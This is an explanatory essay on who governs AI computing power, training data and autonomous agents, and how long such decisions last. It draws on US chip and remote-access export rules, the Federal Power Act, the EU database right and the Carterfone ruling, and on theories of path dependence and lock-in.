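# Computing power, training data and limits on autonomous AI: who decides, and how long the decisions last

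## What is being decided, and who decides it

Public decisions about artificial intelligence now mostly concern three subjects: computing power, training data and autonomous action. Trade ministries decide which countries may buy advanced chips, and utility regulators decide how soon a data centre gets electricity. Courts, legislatures and companies settle the terms for training models on other people's writing, pictures and music. Judges, regulators and diplomats are working out what an AI system may do without a person approving each step, whether it is shopping on a website, running code on a company's servers or selecting a target in war.

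Many participants expect these choices to last. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting the current wave of data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it carries, and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. They may be right, but the US government withdrew its support for one of its most ambitious rules on AI chips four months after issuing it, so whether a decision will last should be checked case by case. Older decisions are a better guide than forecasts because historians can already see their results.

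### Computing power

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or the electricity the chips use. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train a language model, a developer has it predict the next fragment of a word (a token) in a huge body of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors.

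By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One high-end chip from 2023, working at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 475 years. Twenty thousand of these chips could finish in about nine days if they were connected by fast links.

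A cluster of that size is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that 20,000 such chips draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 megawatts of capacity and was running an estimated 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

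Developers pay for this because larger training runs have produced better models. After 2010, the compute used in the largest runs doubled roughly every six months. Sastry and colleagues describe how prediction error falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute increase, though the curve predicts particular skills much less reliably. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. A single answer needs little, but serving millions of users takes a great deal. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training, with inference's share likely to grow.

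A government can intervene at several points because computing power depends on all this hardware. It can refuse an export licence for the chips, delay the grid connection, or buy computing time and share it out.

### Training data

Training data is the text, images, sound, video and code that a model learns from, much of it from the public web. It is hard to restrict because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Researchers call this the copy problem. Societies deal with it mostly through legal tools (intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law). Sastry and colleagues note that these tools are far from perfect, especially across borders.

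The legal tools still have some force. A large developer can be found and sued, and has assets to lose, while a publisher can put its archive behind a login. The harder problem is acting before training happens. Once a model has trained on a novel, the novel's influence is spread across billions of weights, and nobody has an inexpensive, dependable way to remove it short of retraining. A court can award money or forbid further copying, but it can't easily undo the effects of training.

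### AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the result and repeats until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. If a user mentions a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot lists flights, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares fares, fills in the form and pays.

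The line between chatbots and agents is blurry, since many chatbots now search the web. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which speaks for four British regulators, says that looking up live information doesn't make an assistant an agent unless the information feeds a cycle of planning and acting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment and generality. In practice, a product had to manage at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a browser) by itself and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as read them.

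Lawyers care about the distinction between chatbots and agents because an agent can cause harm without a person acting on its output. An agent can break into a website directly, whereas somebody has to run the malicious code a chatbot writes.

Limits on agents need not make them less capable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, how far a system acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs on tests. A very capable agent may still have to ask before it spends money. Legislators can require this by statute, and the agent's maker can require it through default settings. A website's operator can also block the agent entirely.

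### Why chips looked easiest to govern

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argued in February 2024 that compute is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms (the procedures and code that turn data into a model). Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and need permits and power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can cut a user off, and two users cannot occupy the same capacity at once. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. The supply chain is also concentrated. At the time, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

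They rated compute high on all four properties. Data scored low on detectability and concentration, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability. As a warning, they cited the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that anyone could copy from a publication. The nineteen disagreed about which policies would be desirable. They also warned that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that more efficient algorithms would gradually weaken those controls.

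The physical part of the argument has held up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that in 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Google alone held roughly a quarter of the global total. Even Cody (2026), who argues against controls on software in the opinion piece *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, grants that restrictions on lithography equipment have slowed China's access to high-end computing.

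Chip counts have become a weaker guide to what an AI system can do. Regulators favor training compute as a proxy for capability, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains how a threshold can identify the models that deserve scrutiny. But developers now get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) states that "Compute governance, as currently practised, is a governance of training," and a threshold on training compute misses the ability added afterward.

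*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* offers one fix, which it describes as straightforward but imperfect. The fix is to score a system by a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute), where somebody has to choose the weights a and b. A tenfold rise in inference compute adds a fixed amount to the score, so a model trained below a threshold can score as high as one trained above it. A regulator would find this measure hard to apply because training happens before release, whereas inference depends on what each customer does afterwards.

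More efficient ways of building models also make compute thresholds less effective. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Spreading a training run over many sites could make it harder to detect, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether that method can keep pace with the largest data centres, so it is not an established way to avoid the thresholds.

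When computing power is rented, whoever runs the data centre decides who can use it, and that may be a company in a third country. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the US position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules. BIS repeated this view in 2014 and narrowed it only in November 2026.

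In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried controlling models themselves. In a letter of June 12, it told the developer Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

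Cody concludes that chips are heavy and come from few factories, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. The episode only partly supports this. One letter was enough to take the models offline because Anthropic had not released the files. But the order did not remove the ability from the market, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has broadly similar cybersecurity skills, stayed available. Sastry and colleagues had rated trained models medium on excludability, which looks about right.

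### The bodies that decide

The table gives typical powers and speeds. They vary by country, and the entry for trade ministries leans on US practice.

| Body | What it can order | How fast it acts | What can reverse its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ministry | An export licence before a company sends chips or other controlled technology abroad | Days for an order to one company; months to draft a rule, which may then take effect at once | A new rule or letter from the same ministry, often after negotiation; seldom a court |
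| Utility regulator | Terms and charges for a grid connection, including who pays for new lines | Months to years | A new proceeding or an appeal, though the lines stay in the ground |
| Court | Damages, or an injunction against a named party | Days or weeks for a temporary order; often years for a final judgment | An appeal, a settlement or a later statute |
| Legislature | General duties, bans, rights and public spending | Usually months to years | Amendment or repeal by a new majority; in some countries, a constitutional ruling |
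| Standards body | Nothing directly; it publishes specifications that firms adopt or laws cite | Usually one to several years | A revised standard, though older products remain in use |
| Company, by contract | Terms for its customers, suppliers and business partners | Almost at once for its own terms of use; weeks or months for a negotiated deal | Expiry, renegotiation, or a court that voids the term |

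Treaty talks, such as those on autonomous weapons, do not fit any of these rows because a conference of states cannot bind a state that declines to join.

The US trade ministry can make rules quickly because the U.S. Code exempts export controls, with two exceptions, from the standard provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before they issue the final one, and the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* that repeal requires the same steps. The ministry's Bureau of Industry and Security can instead issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and collects comments later. It did so in January 2025 with the roughly 48,000-word *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, then announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. It formally repealed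 the framework only in November 2026, as part of the new rule on rented computing.

The agency named on a decision may also not be the one that made it. BIS (2026) said in its announcement of the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text.

A regulator that never refuses a grid connection can also drive a project to another country by taking too long to approve one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt US data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost it about 550 million dollars over its life, compared with 441 million if electricity prices doubled.

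Companies belong in the table because their terms can apply as widely as a law. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If one of those three changes its usage policy, products that other firms have built on its models have to comply.

### Lock-in, and four questions for each case

Lock-in is a state in which an earlier choice persists because changing it has become too costly or too hard to agree on. A rule's long life isn't enough to show lock-in, because nearly everyone may still like the rule. Lock-in requires people who would choose differently if they were starting afresh, but who keep the earlier choice because they would have to scrap equipment and contracts, or because too many parties would have to change together. The DRCF uses "vendor lock-in" more narrowly, for a customer who is unlikely to switch supplier.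 The 2009 opinion on rented computing shows how hard the broader kind is to diagnose. BIS could have withdrawn it at any time, yet it stood for almost eighteen years while companies built data centres abroad and rented out American chips. It may have lasted because of those investments, or because few officials saw a reason to look at it until AI made rented chips valuable.

Four questions make it possible to compare a chip rule with a copyright judgment or a website's terms of use. Who decided, both formally and in practice? What did they decide? Which alternatives were considered? What would now be hard to undo? The last question needs separate answers for the legal text, which a single signature may change, and for the power lines, trained models and contracts that people have since built around it.

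## Three older decisions and how long they lasted

Three older decisions raised questions much like today's about compute, training data and AI agents. In 1935 the US Congress divided control of electricity between the federal government and the states. In 1996 the European Union gave database makers a new property right, and in 1968 US regulators ruled that telephone customers could attach their own devices to the network. All three still have some legal force, which makes them a skewed sample, since few people remember rules that no longer apply. They can show how a decision lasts, but not how often decisions last.

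### The Federal Power Act of 1935

In the early twentieth century, state and local agencies oversaw nearly all American electricity. In 1927, in a case about power that a Rhode Island company was selling to a utility in Attleboro, Massachusetts, the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate wholesale sales across state lines. No federal agency had authority over those sales either, so nobody regulated them for eight years.

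Congress closed this "Attleboro gap" with the Federal Power Act. The Act gave a federal commission, the predecessor of today's Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales (sales to buyers who will resell the power). The states kept authority over retail sales to users, along with most authority over power plants and local distribution lines. Congress presented the federal role as modest. The Act's opening declaration, now in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, confines federal regulation to "those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States".

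The boundary was fairly easy to follow while local monopolies owned the plants, the wires and the customer accounts. It became harder to follow once independent generators were selling into a grid that crossed most of the country. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the boundary generates "a steady flow of jurisdictional disputes" because the retail market constantly affects the wholesale one.

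That case concerned payments to customers for using less power. Regional grid operators hold auctions in which they accept generators' offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets demand, then pay every accepted generator the price of the last offer accepted. If the next generator wants 40 dollars a unit and a store offers to cut its consumption for 35, the operator can take the store's offer, which lowers the price for everyone. FERC ordered operators to pay as much for such cuts as for generation if wholesale buyers saved money overall. An appeals court threw out the order, which it saw as an attempt to regulate retail customers. The Supreme Court reinstated it, reasoning that FERC was setting a wholesale price even if retail customers responded to it.

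States have also tested the boundary between state and federal authority. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Mktg., LLC* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Maryland because the state had guaranteed a new power plant a different price from the one set by the federally approved auction.

Congress amended the Act's jurisdictional section in 1978, 1992, 2005 and 2015. These amendments gave the commission specific powers but kept the division between wholesale and retail. Congress was willing to remove other parts of the 1935 law, and in 2005 it repealed the law's strict limits on utility holding companies.

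Data centres have renewed disputes over the old boundary between state and federal authority. A large data centre usually buys its power at retail, which states regulate, but the power may reach it over lines that FERC regulates. In October 2025 the Department of Energy urged FERC to regulate the connection of loads of 20 megawatts or more directly to the interstate grid. FERC had historically avoided claiming that authority, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, and state regulators opposed the change. After receiving more than 3,500 pages of comments, FERC declined in June 2026 to claim any new jurisdiction.

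FERC did use the jurisdiction it already had. In *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), one of six orders to regional grid operators, it asserted exclusive authority over how operators study a large load's effect on the transmission system. Its reason was that the resulting upgrades affect federal transmission rates. States would still decide where a data centre may be built, which companies may sell it electricity, and the terms of retail service.

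The 1935 division then became an obstacle for PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to the Chicago area. PJM wanted to be able to curtail data centres that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of its plan, partly because the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other operators had filed new proposals by mid-November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Ninety-one years after the Act, anyone who wants to change how data centres connect still has to work out which parts of the change are wholesale and which are retail.

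### The EU's database right

Before 1996, European countries had different standards for protecting databases. British copyright protected them for the labour of compiling them, while France and the Netherlands required some originality. Britain seemed to produce more databases than its neighbours, which suggested to the European Commission that stronger protection encouraged production.

The Database Directive of 1996 set a common originality standard for copyright and added a second, "sui generis" right. It covers a database of plain facts if the maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The maker can then stop others from copying all or a substantial part of the contents. Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a database that its owner keeps updating can stay protected indefinitely. The Commission hoped the right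 would attract investment and help Europe catch up with the United States.

In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice sharply narrowed the right. British horse-racing authorities had tried to stop the bookmaker William Hill from using their lists of runners. The court held that the required investment can include money spent on collecting existing data, but not money spent on creating data. The right therefore usually does not cover a league's fixture list or a machine's log, because the owner creates the data in the course of its main business.

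A year later the Commission evaluated the directive for the first time. Its staff sent a restricted online survey to the European database industry in August and September 2005 and examined the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial listing, according to Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)*. The directory had 3,092 entries from EU producers in 1998, 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had no proven effect on production. The evidence was weak in either direction, because a count of listings doesn't measure investment and nobody could observe how many databases Europe would have produced without the right.

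The evaluation set out four options: repeal the whole directive, withdraw the sui generis right, amend it, or leave everything as it was (Open Rights Group, *Database Directive*). The Commission decided it needed more evidence and invited comments until 12 March 2006, as EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* noted at the time. It then left the right in place. *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* (2008), a law-journal article, argued that the evidence showed no market failure for the right to correct, since contracts and technical barriers were already available.

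The second evaluation, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), took a year and drew on many more people, through a public consultation with 113 responses, a survey with 171, nineteen expert interviews and a workshop. For production figures it again used the Gale directory, because databases need no registration and neither the contractor nor the industry could suggest a better source. The number of European entries fell from 2001 to 2004, rose steeply until 2008 as publishers moved online, and fell again from 2011 to 2013. Because the database right existed throughout, it seems unlikely to have caused these changes.

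So the Commission again found no proven effect on production. About half of the database owners in the consultation said that the right encouraged investment, but in the workshop and interviews owners mostly valued it as a defence against people they had no contract with. Communia's *Database Directive Study* (2018) reports that users called for repeal because they found the right confusing and ineffective, while some makers defended it as an effective extra layer of protection.

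The right survived two lukewarm reviews partly because the Court of Justice had already removed most of the harm. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) rates both the costs and the benefits as moderate and calls reform "largely disproportionate" to the problems. The burden of proof had also moved, because the Commission could propose the right in the 1990s on the strength of a plausible theory and Britain's lead, but by 2018 anyone who wanted to abolish it had to show that it was doing damage.

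The EU did narrow the database right once large new interests were at stake. Its Data Act of 2023 gives users access to the data that their connected products generate, and it prevents manufacturers from using the right to block that access. In the United States, which is a rough comparison, the Supreme Court refused in 1991 to protect a telephone directory just because somebody had worked hard on it. Congress never passed the database bills that publishers sought later in the decade, yet American producers stayed ahead of European ones.

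### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone system. An oilfield worker could radio a base station, where an operator dialled a number and set the telephone handset in a cradle. The cradle passed the sound in both directions without any electrical connection. Carter had sold about 3,500 of the devices by 1966.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, banned customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. It argued that the system would work only if one company controlled all of it, including the handsets. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found the ban unreasonable and unlawful. Customers could attach a device that did not harm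 the network, although telephone companies could propose reasonable rules to prevent harm.

AT&T took advantage of that last part. Its new terms, in force from January 1969, allowed customers to connect their own equipment electrically only through a protective unit rented from the telephone company. This made independent products more expensive. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that careless connections could damage the network, but it thought that certifying equipment could also prevent this. The FCC adopted a certification programme in 1975. A manufacturer would show that its product met published electrical limits, and the customer would plug it into a standard jack.

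The telephone companies kept up their opposition in court, joined by North Carolina's utility regulators, who wanted states to control attachments. They lost in 1976 and 1977. AT&T also campaigned for the Consumer Communications Reform Act of 1976, which would have given the states authority over attached equipment, but the bill never passed. Answering machines, fax machines and cheap modems soon became ordinary purchases. It therefore took most of a decade and a technical standard to turn the ruling into a right people could use.

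The right also stayed largely limited to the networks the FCC had first applied it to. In 2007 the internet telephone company Skype asked the commission to apply the same principle to mobile networks. The FCC required open access for devices on one block of radio spectrum it was about to auction, but did not extend the principle to mobile networks in general. The ruling has since served as a point of comparison for a bill on whether websites may block users' AI agents.

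### How decisions become hard to change

Economists use the term path dependence for cases in which early, perhaps accidental events shape a later outcome. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as its example. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, employers bought the machines that most typists could use, and retraining was expensive. David argued that this kept an inferior layout in use long after the mechanical reasons for it had gone.

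W. Brian Arthur (1989) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one by one in random order. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A customer who prefers B by a margin d will nevertheless choose A once

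n_A − n_B > d / s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters and s is the benefit that each of them adds. With d = 10 and s = 0.5, a lead of more than 20 customers is enough. Random arrivals will sooner or later give one side a lead of that size, and from then on everybody makes the same choice. Arthur showed that the winner can be the technology with less long-run potential. A small subsidy could have changed the result early on, but the subsidy needed grows with the lead.

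Paul Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political decisions are even more prone to path dependence than markets are. Bad laws are harder to identify than bad products because there is no signal comparable to lost sales. People who would benefit from a change have to organise, while those who already hold authority can use it to protect themselves. Politicians often make rules hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to win office one day.

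The three older decisions show several of these mechanisms at work:

- **Sunk assets and contracts.** Power lines last for decades, and customers pay for them over decades. Moving authority from the states to FERC would leave the lines standing but reopen the question of who pays. Even in its modest orders of June 2026, FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements.
- **Precedent.** Courts have spent ninety years interpreting the words "wholesale" and "retail", so companies can roughly predict where a new arrangement will fall. A better boundary would have to start without that body of cases.
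- **Technical standards.** Once millions of homes had the same telephone jack, going back to AT&T's rented units would have meant breaking equipment that people already owned.
- **Groups that benefit.** State commissions defend their retail authority, and database owners told the Commission that they valued their right. Carterfone created its own defenders, since the firms that began making telephones and modems had every reason to fight the 1976 bill.

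Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that economists find harmful lock-in far too readily. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examines the evidence on keyboards. The best-known support for the rival Dvorak layout came from US Navy tests during the Second World War, which were poorly controlled and may have involved August Dvorak himself. A more careful government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates harmless persistence from the harmful kind. Persistence is harmless if the old choice is as good as any other, or if it looks wrong today but was sensible given what people knew. It is a failure only if people could have recognised the mistake and corrected it with gains that outweighed the expense, and Liebowitz and Margolis found few convincing examples of this.

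Two of the decisions here support them. Carterfone lasted because hardly anyone outside the telephone companies wanted the old system back, so it doesn't count as lock-in. The database right may be useless, but if the Commission's estimates are right, abolishing it would take a good deal of legislative work and bring little benefit. The Federal Power Act is a better candidate for harmful lock-in, because its state-federal boundary produces lawsuits and delays that a legislature starting afresh would probably try to avoid. But state regulators would lose real authority under federal control, and it isn't obvious that FERC would decide local questions better.

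Their argument is also weaker for laws than for keyboards. The maker of a better keyboard could rent out machines cheaply or pay for training, and would profit when people switched. Nobody can buy a bad jurisdictional boundary and sell a better one, so a reformer has to persuade a legislature and faces all of Pierson's obstacles.

### Acting early with little information

David Collingridge described the regulator's difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, changing its course is cheap, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve this, and instead advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, watching for signs of error and keeping alternatives available.

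The Database Directive followed part of that advice by requiring the Commission to report every three years on how the sui generis right was working. Between 1996 and 2018 the Commission produced two evaluations, and neither led it to propose a change. A review clause doesn't achieve much if the rule continues whatever the review finds. An expiry date would have forced the right's defenders to win a new vote to keep it, but it would also have left investors unsure how long their protection would last.

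The FCC did better in the *Carterfone* case, partly by luck. It set a general principle in 1968 and left the technical details open. When AT&T's protective units proved an obstacle, the commission could replace them without revisiting the principle.

### Whether AI makes rules last longer

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that choices made during rapid AI progress could be unusually hard to reverse. They expect that AI systems able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years, with the first atomic bomb coming a few months after the discovery of nuclear fission. Human institutions would not speed up to match. Governments would have to settle large questions in quick succession, including who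 may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds have. Whoever gained an early advantage might be able to keep it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a separate argument about enforcement in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Institutions drift, they write, partly because their members die, change their minds or disagree about what the founders meant. AI systems as capable as people could carry an exact copy of a set of goals, check one another for errors and apply the same rules for as long as the hardware lasted. A sufficiently dominant institution could then preserve its values for an extremely long time. This argument is about what would become possible, and it gives no reason to expect any particular chip rule or copyright judgment to last that way.

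Lawyers who study new technology often worry instead that it moves faster than legislation, so laws are out of date soon after they pass. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant et al., 2011) calls this the pacing problem. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example. It required digital audio recorders to limit repeat copying and made manufacturers pay royalties. Seven years later an appeals court held that a portable MP3 player fell outside the Act, largely because the music came from a computer's hard drive. By then listeners were moving their music onto computers, where the Act hardly applied. On this view, faster progress in AI would only shorten a rule's useful life. Some rules, such as the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, are abandoned before they can go out of date.

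These views conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can stay in force long after it is obsolete. The recording Act is still law. So is the database right, which was written with CD-ROM publishers in mind and which the Commission was still trying to fit to sensor data in 2018. In all these cases, the parts tied to a particular device went out of date quickly, such as the copy-control circuit of 1992 and AT&T's protective unit of 1969. The parts that lasted gave somebody authority or a right in general terms, such as "wholesale" or "substantial investment". If AI follows the same pattern, a threshold set at a specific number of training operations will probably need replacing within a few years, while a decision about which agency sets the threshold could last much longer.

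None of these cases can test the stronger claim by MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they all happened at ordinary speed. Courts had time to adjust the Federal Power Act because the changes in the grid took ninety-one years. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, a comparable amount of change would take about nine years, which is less time than the Commission needed to produce its first evaluation of the database right.

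## US controls on exported chips and rented computing power

For years, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them. The chips stayed in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, and the company's engineers logged in from Beijing. Under the 2009 opinion on rented computing, this did not count as an export to China. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires an export licence for large arrangements of this kind.

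### What the rule requires

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone exporting an advanced AI chip needs an export licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use the chip to supply a "significant" volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the official list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The licence requirement also covers re-exporting the chip from one foreign country to another and transferring it within a foreign country, but it does not cover the rental service itself.

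In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a seller cannot avoid liability by not asking who the tenants are. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat.

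A change of use after the sale can also require an export licence. If a data centre in Vietnam buys chips to serve local banks and signs a large Chinese tenant two years later, its owner then needs a licence, although the chips never leave the building. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, since the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

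Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain an export licence. Those that continue to supply them without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means losing access to the next generation of chips.

A separate rule now requires an export licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exclusion applies only to this rule, so an American cloud company can install chips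 in Malaysia without an export licence but still needs one before it supplies a large Chinese tenant there.

BIS also issued a rule that made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Chipmakers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show that it isn't, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a restricted country.

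US export controls have a large gap. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, because installing a chip in Texas is not an export.

### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is

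TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, and multiplying that rate by the bit length roughly evens this out. BIS uses the highest value a chip reaches at any bit length. It leaves out the speed gained from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and inflates the figures in Nvidia's advertising.

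Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, its leading chip of 2023, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, or about 989.5 trillion without. Multiplying 989.5 by the bit length of 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 H100s are enough to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. It takes far fewer of the newer B200 or B300 chips.

| Chip | Operations per second without sparsity (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
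|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | about 13,500 | 4 | about 54,000 | about 223 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the leading developers and would draw about one megawatt, based on the power figure from Sastry and colleagues. Still, a Chinese company renting just under the limit could train a respectable model, such as the one with 100 billion weights described earlier, in about seven and a half months.

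BIS counts the computing power of data centres together if they are "linked". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this means they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP and stays below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs an export licence. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

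A customer could get around this rule by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for training, which needs fast links between chips, but much less so for inference, where each user's request can go to a different building. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train at home and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). TPP measures speed, not total work, so on its face the rule treats 800 H100s rented for a day more strictly than 700 rented for a year.

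### From the first controls to the November rule

The Commerce Department first restricted advanced AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. The rule identified these chips by both their computing speed and their interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It also finds that they relied too much on interconnect speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

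A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped interconnect speed from the test and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure, with a limit of 4,800 for a single data-centre chip. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit. Companies headquartered in China also needed an export licence for delivery anywhere in the world, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian owner.

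The much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required an export licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners would have been largely free to buy, and countries under an arms embargo would have been refused. Most countries fell in between, each capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with some routes for trusted companies to get more. BIS also added a control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

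Exporters had until May 15, 2025, 120 days after the rule was published, to comply. Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and US allies, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Morrison Foerster writes that companies were unsure which parts of it still counted as official guidance. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the category for model weights, although by then the department had used other export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

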